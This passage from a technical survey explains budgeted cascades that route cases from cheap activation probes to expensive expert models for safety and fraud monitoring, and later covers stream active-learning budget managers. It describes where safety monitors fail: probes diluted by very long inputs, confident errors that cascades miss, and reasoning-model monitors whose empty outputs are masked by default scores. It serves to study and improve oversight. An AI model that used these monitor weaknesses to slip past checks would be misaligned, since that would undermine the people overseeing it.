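The firm doesn't know the correct label when a case arrives, so it can't calculate the delegation value directly. Pona and colleagues run the safety probe and the expert on labelled past cases, calculate the delegation value of each, and train a small auxiliary probe to predict that value from the same activations. When a new case arrives, the cascade calls the expert if the predicted value is above a threshold, and then replaces the safety probe's score with the expert's. Each decision depends on only one case, so the rule works when cases arrive in a stream.

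They also tried a simpler target, which is 1 if the probe is wrong and the expert is right, and 0 otherwise. It did worse, especially with a poor expert, because it does not distinguish large improvements from small ones.

### Setting the threshold

A firm could set the threshold by trying many values on past cases and keeping one that stayed within budget. But among 100 candidates, some will stay within budget by luck. Pona and colleagues use a statistical procedure, Learn-then-Test, that limits this risk:

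1. On one set of past cases, estimate the cost and the accuracy of each candidate threshold. Discard any candidate that another matches or beats on both.
2. Sort the remaining candidates from the strictest, which sends the fewest cases to the expert, to the most generous.
3. On a separate set of past cases, test each candidate in that order. The hypothesis to reject is that its true sending rate is over the budget.
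4. Stop at the first candidate that fails the test. Of those that passed, use the one that had the best accuracy in step 1.

For example, suppose the payment firm wants to send at most 4% of payments to review and accepts a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that sends more. It tests thresholds on 10,000 past payments, and a threshold passes only if it would have sent 374 or fewer to review. If the threshold's true rate were 4% or more, a count that low would occur less than 10% of the time. Because the firm tests the thresholds in a fixed order, it can test many of them without adding to the risk. It can choose an over-budget threshold only if the first over-budget one in that order passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

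The guarantee covers the expected share of cases, so the budget holds on average, but spending on a particular day can still exceed it. Because of the first step, the firm may also spend less than its budget if sending more cases did not improve accuracy on past data.

The same procedure can instead guarantee accuracy while keeping the number of expert calls as low as possible. Each test then checks whether the cascade's error rate is too high, and the candidate thresholds are tested in order from the lowest estimated error to the highest. A cost guarantee is always possible because a firm can send no cases to the expert, but the procedure may be unable to guarantee the required accuracy, in which case it returns no threshold.

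Pona and colleagues tested the accuracy guarantee by splitting their data at random 500 times, with a target of at least 80% accuracy and a 10% risk of failure. They compared it with a plain rule that accepts any threshold with 80% accuracy on the calibration cases:

| | Learn-then-Test | Plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials that returned one and missed the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
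| Average share of cases sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The plain rule targets exactly 80% and misses nearly half the time. Meeting the target reliably takes more than twice as many expert calls, and a third of the time the firm gets no threshold. The budget guarantee also held. With a 30% budget and the same 10% risk limit, the full procedure went over budget in 3% of trials with a strong expert and 4% with a weak one.

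### Results with a strong expert

The main experiments used four datasets from McKenzie and colleagues' work: conversations about online harm (Anthropic HH), clinical notes (MTSamples), dialogues between doctors and patients (MTS-Dialog) and requests to use software tools (ToolACE). They used 1,380 cases to train the auxiliary probe and 1,586 for calibration and testing. Both probes read the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the strong expert was the much larger Gemma-3-27B.

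With a budget that allowed expert calls on 35% of cases, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat uncertainty routing by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one.) The gains did not depend on the calibrated threshold. They were 3.8 and 2.8 points when Pona and colleagues instead sent a fixed share of each batch to the expert, ranked by predicted delegation value. This ranking also kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets when both methods combined the probe's and expert's scores in the same way. Otherwise, the new method replaces the probe's score with the expert's, while uncertainty routing averages the two, and this difference could account for part of the gains.

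The choice of cases differed most between datasets. With a 20% budget, the two rules divided their calls as follows:

| Dataset | Average delegation value | Share sent by Calibrate-Then-Delegate | Share sent by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | +0.238 | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| MTS-Dialog | +0.140 | 31.5% | 11.3% |
| MTSamples | +0.102 | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| ToolACE | +0.093 | 7.5% | 35.3% |

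Uncertainty routing used the expert most on ToolACE, where the expert helped least. Within Anthropic HH and MTS-Dialog, the cases it chose benefited slightly more from the expert, on average, than those the new method chose, but it chose only about a third as many. Much of the new method's advantage therefore seems to come from the auxiliary probe learning which kinds of conversation the expert handles better. The probe learned this from the same four datasets, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

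The predictions were only moderately good. For the strong expert, their rank correlation with the true delegation values was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

### Two cases

Two cases show what uncertainty routing gets wrong. Both come from a run with a 20% budget and simpler probes, which average activations over all tokens.

The first is a wrist radiology report that the dataset labels low-stakes. The probe correctly gave it a low score, 0.051. Although this was far from the 0.5 threshold, it was close to the median of its batch, so uncertainty routing ranked the report 24th of 128 and sent it to the expert. The expert wrongly scored it at about 1.00. Even the average of the two scores, about 0.53, is above the threshold. The auxiliary probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66 (the true value was −0.95), so Calibrate-Then-Delegate did not call the expert.

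In the other case, a user asks a chatbot how to damage someone's car and gets an answer about puncturing a tyre. The probe confidently classed the conversation as low-stakes, so uncertainty routing ranked it 100th of 128 and did not send it to the expert. The auxiliary probe's prediction was above the threshold, so its routing did send the conversation to the expert. The expert corrected the mistake, for a delegation value of about +1.00.

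### When the expert is worse than the probe

A firm may pay for a check that is worse on average than the one it already has. Pona and colleagues tested this case by using Llama-3.2-1B, the small model that supplied the activations, as a weak expert. Delegating to it had a negative average value on all four datasets.

It was still right on some cases that the probe got wrong, and the auxiliary probe could find several of them. At the 35% budget, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat uncertainty routing by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The average delegation value of the cases it sent was positive on every dataset, but on the clinical notes it was only 0.057 and was negative in one of three training runs.

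The larger difference was in how often each method used the weak expert. Calibrate-Then-Delegate sent it about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed 80%, because sending more did not improve the results. Uncertainty routing has a quota, so it sent the full 80%. Averaging the probe's and the expert's scores limited the damage to its accuracy, but it still made the extra calls. If the expert's score replaces the probe's instead of being averaged with it, any rule with a quota of 100% gives the same results as the weak expert alone, however well the rule ranks the cases. A firm that buys a new check should therefore cap spending on it without requiring that the full budget be used.

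### Inputs much longer than the training examples

A cascade that relies on the probe's confidence can't correct a case that the probe confidently gets wrong, and a change in the inputs can produce many such cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this when they built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short inputs, but users can paste in whole code libraries. The long test inputs had up to a million tokens.

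| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

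The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens. In an input of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 90 tokens makes up one ten-thousandth of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a very long input still dilutes the signal.

Training on long inputs solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that could learn from short inputs alone. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so extra text can't dilute the score. But longer inputs have more tokens that might score highly by accident, and false alarms rose. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

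They then combined this probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats a case as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and it sends only the cases in between to the language model. The thresholds are fixed in advance, so the cascade doesn't need a batch of cases. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The uncertainty is large enough that most of the differences between cascades could be due to chance. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini services.

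These results don't show whether delegation value would work better on long inputs. The auxiliary probe also uses activations, and Pona and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kinds of conversation.

### Probes that do more work on difficult inputs

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) build a cascade inside a single probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Their *truncated polynomial classifier* starts with the same sum and can add up to four more terms. The second-order term uses products of two activations, the third-order term products of three, and so on.

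After each term, the program converts the running total into a probability and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, it stops if the probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. It would therefore stop if the linear part gave 0.97, but would add the second-order term and check again if the linear part gave 0.60. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so that the classifier works at every stopping point. When they trained all the terms together, the versions with fewer terms were unreliable.

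Each added term has 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe, so stopping early saves computation. In tests on harmful prompts with Gemma-3-27B, the cascade performed about as well as the full classifier and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. But the full classifier was only slightly better than the linear probe, raising the F1 score by between 0.04 and 1.35 points across four language models, and adding a term sometimes made the results worse. The stopping rule also has the same weakness as uncertainty routing, because the cascade stops when the linear part is confident, even if it is wrong.

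### Expensive checks that return nothing

A cascade can also fail because the expensive check returns no answer. Reasoning models are language models that write out hidden working before they reply, and this working counts towards any limit on the length of the response. The limit caps the cost of each call, and an operator who wants only a single number back may set it so low that the model can reach it before replying.

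Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as safety monitors with a limit of 16 tokens. Each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. The software that read the responses replaced each empty one with a default score, which hid the failure.

o3 gave a valid score half the time at a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 tokens for harmful prompts with a string of machine-generated text added. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the harmful content, the length and the added text, and Leong did not test how far these limits apply to other models. But an operator who chose a limit using harmless prompts could find that it fails on harmful ones.

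If a cascade replaces the probe's score with the expert's, giving an empty expert response a default score would overwrite the probe's real score. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a failure, so that the cascade can keep the probe's score or repeat the call with a higher limit.

### A fixed threshold under drift

The guarantees in Calibrate-Then-Delegate assume that live cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a change in the mix of traffic can break them. At the 20% budget, the threshold sent about 32% of Anthropic HH conversations and about 10% of the other cases to the strong expert. Anthropic HH makes up a little under a third of the test cases, so the overall rate was about 17%. If its share rose to two thirds, the same threshold would send about 24% of cases and exceed the budget, even if nothing changed within any of the four datasets.

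The payment firm could see a larger jump. Suppose it sets a threshold on the lookup's score that sends 4% of payments to review, which is 400 a day at a cost of 2,000. Then a phone maker releases an update that makes many familiar devices look new, and 12% of payments exceed the threshold. The firm now orders 1,200 reviews a day at a cost of 6,000. Including the lookup, its daily spending rises from 2,500 to 6,500, but it gains little because most of the extra payments it reviews are genuine. The reviews would also take 144 hours of analysts' time a day instead of 48. If the team can't grow, it will leave two thirds of the flagged payments unreviewed, including some frauds that the analysts used to catch.

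Drift can also make the firm spend too little. If fraudsters start using their victims' own devices, fewer payments will exceed the threshold, so the firm will stay within its budget but catch less fraud.

A quota, such as the one in uncertainty routing, prevents overspending because it sends the same share of cases to the expensive check whatever the scores are. This suits a firm with a fixed number of analysts, if it can wait for a batch.

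The firm can detect overspending by counting reviews. After the first 1,000 payments of the day, it would have ordered about 120 instead of 40. A loss of accuracy is harder to detect. Firms without recent labels often watch the distribution of the model's scores, and Leong tested how well this works for safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit that unchanged streams rarely reach.

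The test covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. In the remaining runs, the monitor raised an alarm either before the change or on the unchanged stream as well.

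These figures don't measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have shifted. The prompts also changed all at once. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the monitor detected the shift in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the prompts changed.

Harmless but varied traffic can also set off the alarm. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, computer code and creative writing, and ran the monitor on them with one of the classifiers. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong describes this experiment as exploratory, but a firm should still calibrate on the traffic it actually gets.

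The same applies to a cascade's threshold. A firm can recalibrate it on recent cases, and it needs no labels for a guarantee on cost, because it only has to count how many cases each threshold would send to the expensive check. But it must first collect enough new cases, and each day at the old threshold costs the payment firm another 4,000. A threshold that adjusts as payments arrive can avoid most of that delay.

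## Keeping to the budget as inputs arrive

The payment firm must decide whether to review a payment before it has seen the ones that follow. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, compare this to the secretary problem, in which a manager interviews applicants one at a time and must hire or reject each one before meeting the next. Unlike the manager, the firm can pay for many reviews, and its payments never stop arriving. If it spends too much in the morning, a fraud in the evening goes unreviewed, but if it is too strict, it ends the day with money it can no longer use to review payments that have already gone through.

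A *budget manager* is the part of a selection policy that keeps spending near the budget as inputs arrive. It takes a score for each input, such as a fraud probability or a predicted delegation value, and returns whether to check that input. Most budget managers come from research on *active learning*, which collects labels to retrain a model rather than to decide the current case. The budget in this research is usually an average share of inputs, so a 20% budget covers labels for an average of one input in five. The score is usually the model's *certainty*, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, and the budget manager selects the least certain inputs.

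Nearly all of this work dates from before 2025 and uses small classifiers such as decision trees. The rules for allocating the budget carry over to newer models because they require only a score, but the accuracy results may not carry over.

Choosing which inputs to check is easier if a firm can wait a little before deciding. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe window-based methods, which collect a fixed number of inputs and buy checks for the few most worth checking. At 10,000 payments a day, a firm that could hold each payment for ten minutes would have about 70 to compare. The methods below are for firms that must decide on each input as it arrives.

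### Counters and thresholds

The simplest budget manager is a spending counter. It divides the number of checks run so far by the number of inputs so far, and allows another check only if the result is below the budget. Used alone with a 20% budget, it checks payments 1, 6, 11 and so on, whatever their scores. It is more useful as a limit on another rule.

A counter that runs from the first day also lets unused purchases accumulate. If the firm has bought checks for only 10% of its first 10,000 payments, it has 1,000 unused purchases and could buy checks for the next 1,250 payments in a row. The firm's analysts could not keep up. Counting only recent payments avoids this.

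A fixed threshold triggers a check whenever certainty is below a set level, so the number of checks changes when the scores do, as in the phone-update example. Scores can also change without drift. As a model learns, it becomes more certain, and the threshold triggers fewer and fewer checks.

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data*, proposed a variable threshold. It starts at 1 and works as follows:

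1. If the counter shows that spending has reached the budget, buy nothing and leave the threshold alone.
2. If the model's certainty is below the threshold, buy the label and lower the threshold by 1%.
3. Otherwise, buy nothing and raise the threshold by 1%.

When drift makes the model uncertain about many inputs at once, the confidence threshold falls, so the firm buys labels only for the least certain ones. The threshold rises when the model is uncertain about few inputs, so the firm still buys some labels.

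*Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (Luong, Nguyen and Liew, 2020) identifies a flaw in the rule, which ends up selecting about 50% of inputs however large the budget. The paper's proof assumes that certainty is uniformly distributed, but the rule's steps suggest that the result is more general. Raising the threshold by 1% almost exactly cancels lowering it by 1%, so the threshold can stay around one level only if the rule selects inputs about as often as it skips them. On the Electricity data set, the selection rate quickly settled at 50% with budgets of both 70% and 90%.

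Luong and colleagues' remedy is to buy labels at random when the model is certain, with probability $2(B-0.5)$ for a budget $B$. At a 70% budget, this means buying 40% of the labels that the threshold would exclude, which adds 20% of all labels to the 50% bought under the threshold. Accuracy then kept rising with the budget instead of levelling off.

The remedy changes nothing for budgets of 50% or less, which most firms have, because the counter is what limits purchases at those budgets. With a budget of 20%, the threshold accepts about half of the payments it is applied to, so the firm can apply it to only about 40% of payments. The firm lets the other 60% through without looking at their scores. Unequal steps work better. If the firm lowers the threshold by 4% after each purchase and raises it by 1% after each refusal, the changes balance at one purchase for every four refusals, which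 matches the 20% budget.

### Why some checks must be random

A model can become wrong about cases it classifies with confidence. In their later paper, *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues point out that the most uncertain cases lie near the boundary between classes, so a policy that requests labels only for those cases can miss changes far from the boundary.

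Suppose the payment firm's model gives 8,000 of the day's 10,000 payments a fraud probability below 1%, but 80 of those 8,000 are frauds from a new scam that costs the firm 16,000 a day. The firm's analysts review the 400 most suspicious payments, so they see none of the new frauds. Further reviews chosen this way will not reveal the scam.

If the firm instead chooses 40 of its 400 reviews at random, about 32 of them fall in the confident group each day. Each of those has a 1% chance of being one of the new frauds, and the analyst recognises 90% of the new frauds reviewed. Over a week, the firm has an 87% chance of finding at least one. To make room for the random reviews, it gives up the 40 least suspicious of its targeted ones. One discovery doesn't show how large the problem is, but the analysts then know where to look. Random checks also deter people who would otherwise learn which payments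 escape review, and they let the firm correct its error estimates for the way it selected cases.

Two of Zliobaite and colleagues' strategies add randomness to the choice of which inputs to check. One of them, the randomised variable threshold, multiplies the threshold by a random number before each decision, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. A larger standard deviation makes the choice more random. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, set it to 1, which is large. With a threshold of 0.60, an input with a certainty of 0.50 then has a 57% chance of getting a check, and one with a certainty of 0.95 still has a 28% chance.

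The split strategy samples at random in a set share of cases and uses the variable threshold in the rest, as defined in *skactiveml.stream.Split*, scikit-activeml's Python implementation. This is the better choice for a monitoring firm because the firm knows which labels came from the random part and each input's chance of being in it. With a randomised threshold, the chance of being selected differs for every input and changes after every decision.

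### The percentile filter

A percentile filter compares each new score with recent ones instead of with a fixed level. Kottke, Krempl and Spiliopoulou, in *Probabilistic Active Learning in Datastreams*, describe it in these steps:

1. Add the new score to a window of the latest $w$ scores and drop the oldest.
2. Find the cut-off that leaves a share $b$ of the window at or above it, where $b$ is the budget.
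3. Buy a check if the new score is at or above the cut-off.

Here a high score means that a check would be useful. With a window of 10 and a budget of 20%, the filter triggers a check if the new score is one of the two highest in the window. With a suitable data structure, the program doesn't need to sort the window each time, and the work per input grows only with the logarithm of the window's size.

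Suppose the last ten payments had suspicion scores of 20, 55, 10, 35, 15, 60, 25, 5, 40 and 30, from oldest to newest. The table shows the next ten payments both if the scores continue as before and if a change such as the phone update adds 30 to every score.

| Payment | Ordinary score | Cut-off | Filter buys? | Raised score | Cut-off | Filter buys? | Fixed threshold of 50 buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
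| 1 | 45 | 55 | No | 75 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | 45 | No | 45 | 60 | No | No |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | Yes | 100 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | No | 60 | 75 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | No | 40 | 75 | No | No |
| 6 | 25 | 45 | No | 55 | 75 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 52 | 52 | Yes | 82 | 82 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 35 | 52 | No | 65 | 82 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 5 | 52 | No | 35 | 82 | No | No |
| 10 | 22 | 52 | No | 52 | 82 | No | Yes |

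With ordinary scores, a fixed threshold of 50 triggers the same checks as the filter, two in ten payments. When the scores rise, the fixed threshold triggers seven in ten and will continue at that rate. The filter triggers three, because it compares the first raised scores with ordinary ones still in its window. By the tenth payment, the window holds only raised scores and the filter is no longer overspending.

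The filter works less well when scores follow a slow trend. If every score were slightly higher than the one before, each would be the highest in the window, and the filter would select every payment for a check. If scores fell steadily, it would select none. The filter also doesn't track how much of the budget it has used, so it never makes up for either error.

Kottke and colleagues' balanced version adds that memory. Let $n$ be the number of inputs so far, $m$ the number of checks bought, and $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ the highest and lowest scores in the window. The cut-off $\theta$ becomes

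$$\theta_{\text{bal}} = \theta - \frac{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}{w_{\text{tol}}}\,(bn - m).$$

The term in brackets is how many purchases the firm is behind its budget. Suppose that after 100 payments it should have bought 20 checks but has bought 23, that scores in the window run from 5 to 70, and that $w_{\text{tol}}$ is 50. The cut-off rises by 65/50 × 3 = 3.9, from 52 to 55.9. If the firm had bought only 17, the cut-off would fall to 48.1. Once the firm is 50 checks over budget, the cut-off has risen by the whole range of scores and purchases almost stop.

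In the published pseudocode, this line multiplies $b$ by $(n - m)$, which could only lower the cut-off, so anyone copying it should check the line. The form above agrees with scikit-activeml's *BalancedIncrementalQuantileFilter*, whose documentation describes a correction in either direction. The filter defaults to a window of 100 and a $w_{\text{tol}}$ of 50.

Both versions spend the budget whether or not the checks are worth their cost. On a day with hardly any suspicious payments, the filter still sends the top 20% to review. A firm can prevent this by also requiring each check to be worth at least what it costs.

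### A price for checks of different costs

The percentile filter counts purchases, not money. That is enough for labels that all cost the same and for filling in missing features at a uniform price, as Beyer, Büttner and colleagues did with one. But a firm that buys lookups at 0.05 and reviews at 5.00 needs to control the amount spent. It can do so by adjusting the price $\lambda$ after every input:

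$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(c - b)\}.$$

Here $c$ is what the firm has just spent on the input, $b$ is the average budget per input and $\eta$ is the step size. Spending more than $b$ raises the price, so fewer checks are worth buying, and spending less lowers it. Advertisers who bid in online auctions use similar rules to make a budget last through the day, a task they call *budget pacing*.

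The payment firm has a budget of 0.25 per payment and runs the lookup on every payment. A payment with no review costs 0.05, so the price falls by 0.20$\eta$. A payment with a review costs 5.05, so the price rises by 4.80$\eta$. The rises and falls balance when the firm reviews one payment for every 24 it doesn't, or 4% of payments, which uses exactly the whole budget. The unequal steps suggested above for the variable threshold work in the same way.

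The update also limits total overspending, whatever the payments look like. Each input moves the price by at least $\eta(c-b)$, since the floor at zero can only push it higher. Adding up these movements over a stream gives

$$\text{total spent} - \text{total budget} \le \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta}.$$

A review saves at most 180, when fraud is certain, so the firm buys no reviews at a price above 36. This limits how high the price can go. With a starting price of 3.6 and a step of 0.01, the firm can therefore never be more than about 3,245 over budget, even after a year.

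The step size determines how fast the firm recovers from a shift. After the phone update, 12% of payments qualify for review at the old price of 3.6, and the firm spends 0.40 too much on each payment. Suppose that the share that qualifies falls steadily as the price rises and reaches 4% at a price of 7.2. On average, the price then behaves as follows:

| Step size | Payments until the price is halfway to its new level | Total overspending on the way | Price rise after one review |
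|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,200 | 3,600 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 620 | 360 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 36 | 0.48 |

A firm that never adjusted its price would overspend by 4,000 every day, so even the smallest step is an improvement. But a large step makes the price swing widely. With a step of 1, a single review would raise the price from 7.2 to 12, and the next payment would need a fraud probability of 33% instead of 20% to qualify. The price would take 24 payments to come back down, so whether a payment was reviewed would depend largely on how recent the last review was. A common compromise in work on pacing is a step proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 payments, that suggests a step of about 0.01, although the right scale depends on the units of cost and value.

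The firm still has to enforce its hard cap separately. The price update also does not correct the scores, so many of the reviews still go to genuine payments from customers with updated phones.

### Spending more after drift

The methods so far aim to spend the budget evenly. But labels are more useful just after the relation between inputs and labels changes, because many old labels are then misleading. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, raise the budget when a detector finds drift, then cut it below normal until total spending is back to what it would have been without the increase.

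With a normal budget $b$, a raised budget $b_{\text{high}}$ and a reduced budget $b_{\text{low}}$, the number of inputs at the raised rate is

$$T_{\text{high}} = \Delta T\,\frac{b-b_{\text{low}}}{b_{\text{high}}-b_{\text{low}}},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the length of the whole adjustment. For example, a firm with a normal budget of 10% might spend at 30% for 500 inputs and then at 5% for 2,000. It buys 150 labels and then 100, which makes 250 for 2,500 inputs, or 10%. Castellani and colleagues did best with a short, sharp increase, to four times the normal budget for 143 inputs followed by half the normal budget for 857.

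They tested this on nine data streams, seven of which had a drift introduced halfway through. The approach significantly improved accuracy for every combination of methods they compared, using the same total number of labels. In some cases, a model trained with labels for 5% of inputs came close to the accuracy of one trained with labels for all of them.

The result depends on detecting the drift. Detectors that monitor the error on purchased labels did poorly when labels were few or late. On one data set, ADWIN, a well-known detector, worked well only with a budget above 25% and a delay of less than 200 inputs. Otherwise it missed the drift or detected it after the model had recovered. Castellani and colleagues therefore used a detector that monitors only the inputs. This suited their experiment, which created drift by corrupting the most informative features, but the detector would miss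 a telephone scam that leaves the payment details looking the same.

If the detector raises a false alarm over December's foreign purchases, the firm uses its extra labels on a harmless change. It then has only half the usual number of checks to catch any real scam that begins in the next 2,000 payments. Castellani and colleagues leave open how to handle several drifts close together, or one that lasts a long time.

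In *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2024) argue that the compensating cut leaves the model too little freedom to adapt. Their method raises the budget for a set period after each detected drift. On seven artificial and seven real streams, they report better performance than earlier strategies with a similar or smaller number of labels. But without a compensating cut, the total number of checks depends on how often the detector signals drift. Raising a 10% budget to 30% for 500 inputs adds 100 checks per alarm. That suits a firm that can hire extra analysts for a week, but not one with a fixed team.

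### Labels that arrive late

Active-learning research usually assumes that a label arrives at once, and each budget manager suffers differently when it doesn't.

A spending counter must count a label when the firm orders it. Suppose it instead counts labels on arrival, labels take 300 payments to arrive, and the budget allows labels for 20% of payments. The firm will order a label for every payment until about the 375th, when the 75 labels that have arrived reach 20% of payments. By then it has ordered five times its allowance, and it must order none for about the next 1,500 payments to get back within budget. The price update should also count labels when the firm orders them. If the cost of a review is known only when it ends, the firm should enter an estimate when it orders the review and correct it afterwards.

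Late labels cause thresholds and percentile filters to keep selecting similar inputs, because the model stays uncertain about them until a label arrives. A fixed threshold buys labels for all of them and overspends, while a percentile filter keeps to its budget but spends it on near-duplicates. The delay doesn't affect which inputs random selection chooses, although their labels may be out of date when they arrive.

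Castellani and colleagues reduce the duplication by guessing each missing label from the input's three nearest labelled neighbours. Recent neighbours count much more than old ones. With the settings they used, a neighbour ten time steps away has a weight of 0.37, and one twenty steps away has 0.02. The program updates the model with the guesses, computes the new input's usefulness, and replaces each guess when the true label arrives.

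An earlier method required the delay to be specified in advance, and assuming the wrong delay lowered its accuracy by 0.87 points on average. Guessing from neighbours doesn't require the delay and did consistently better, even when the earlier method used the correct average delay. Accuracy still fell as delays grew.

### How much the choice of labels matters

Korycki and Krawczyk compared ways of buying labels on eight real streams with budgets from 1% to 50%. They also tested *self-labelling*, in which the model trains on its own confident predictions as if they were true labels. Self-labels cost nothing and are meant to get more out of the labels the firm has bought, but they are not checks because they provide no outside evidence.

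The program first decides whether to buy a label. If it doesn't buy one and the model's certainty is above a second threshold, it trains the model on its own prediction. One version sets this threshold at $\tanh(2(\epsilon + 1/k))$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $\epsilon$ is the error rate on purchased labels plus its standard deviation. With two classes, the model must be 83% certain when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 92% certain when it is 0.3, so the required certainty rises as errors increase.

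The table gives accuracy for one type of decision tree, the Randomized Hoeffding Tree, as a simple average of the published results for the eight streams.

| Budget | Labels bought at random | Randomised variable threshold | Same threshold with self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 44.1% |
| 5% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 51.8% |
| 20% | 50.2% | 51.2% | 56.7% |
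| 50% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 59.1% |

Choosing labels by uncertainty added at most one point over buying them at random, perhaps partly because the threshold was so heavily randomised. Buying more labels made a much larger difference. But Luong and colleagues' model had a slightly better average rank across 20 data sets when it trained on 70% of the labels than when it trained on all of them.

Self-labelling raised average accuracy by four to seven points, but it caused large losses in some cases. On a stream of spam messages with a 10% budget, it raised the accuracy of the Randomized Hoeffding Tree from 54% to 77% but cut that of RCD, an ensemble that stores a separate model for each past state of the data, from 67% to 44%. On a stream of poker hands, it made the tree less accurate at every budget.

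Aguiar and Cano warn of confirmation bias, in which a model comes to rely on its own wrong labels. Fraud monitoring is especially exposed to this. If the model rates the payments in a new scam as 99% likely to be genuine, it will label them genuine, and training on those labels will push its ratings higher. A firm that wants to use self-labelling should first test it with its own model and past payments. It should also keep buying labels for a random sample of the payments the model is most confident about, and judge the model only on bought labels.

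## Buying features whose usefulness changes

A budget manager controls how much the firm spends, but the firm also has to choose which features to buy, and the best choice changes. For example, if fraudsters started using their victims' devices, the device lookup would become less useful, but the acquisition policies described earlier would keep buying it until somebody retrained them.

In *Active feature acquisition on data streams under feature drift*, Beyer, Büttner and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for data streams in which cases arrive with some features missing. The method can buy at most one missing feature per case, and it updates its estimate of each feature's usefulness as the stream arrives.

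### Merit and quality

The method works as follows:

1. Keep a window of recent labelled cases.
2. For each feature, find its average value in each class and measure how far apart the averages are. Count only true values, not values that a program has filled in.
3. Divide this *separation* by the feature's cost to get its *merit*.
4. When a case arrives, find its missing feature with the highest merit and calculate a quality score for the case.
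5. Give the score to a budget manager, either the percentile filter or the spending counter. If it approves, buy the feature.
6. Make the prediction, then add the case and its label to the window.

With two classes, the separation of a numerical feature is the difference between its averages in the two classes. With more classes, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between every pair of class averages.

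Suppose a feature averages 0.7 for frauds and 0.1 for genuine payments, and costs 2. Its separation is 0.6, and its merit, which is separation divided by cost, is 0.3. Another feature has a separation of 0.2 but costs 0.5, so its merit is 0.4. The policy buys the second feature because it gives more separation for the money. But since the policy can buy only one feature per case, it can spend the savings only on other cases, even if this payment is large enough to justify the better feature.

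A firm that uses this measure should first put its features on a common scale, because an amount in cents has 100 times the separation of the same amount in euros. For categorical features, the method compares each value's share across classes. The published formula adds up the signed differences, which always sum to zero because the shares in each class sum to one, so an implementation should use absolute differences.

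The quality score is the average merit of the features the case would have after the purchase. If $K$ is the set of known features, it is

$$\text{quality}(x) = \frac{\sum_{f \in K}\text{merit}(f) + \max_{f \notin K}\text{merit}(f)}{|K|+1}.$$

For example, a payment with known features of merit 0.4 and 0.1 and a missing feature of merit 0.5 has a quality of 1.0/3, or about 0.33.

### How long the window takes to react

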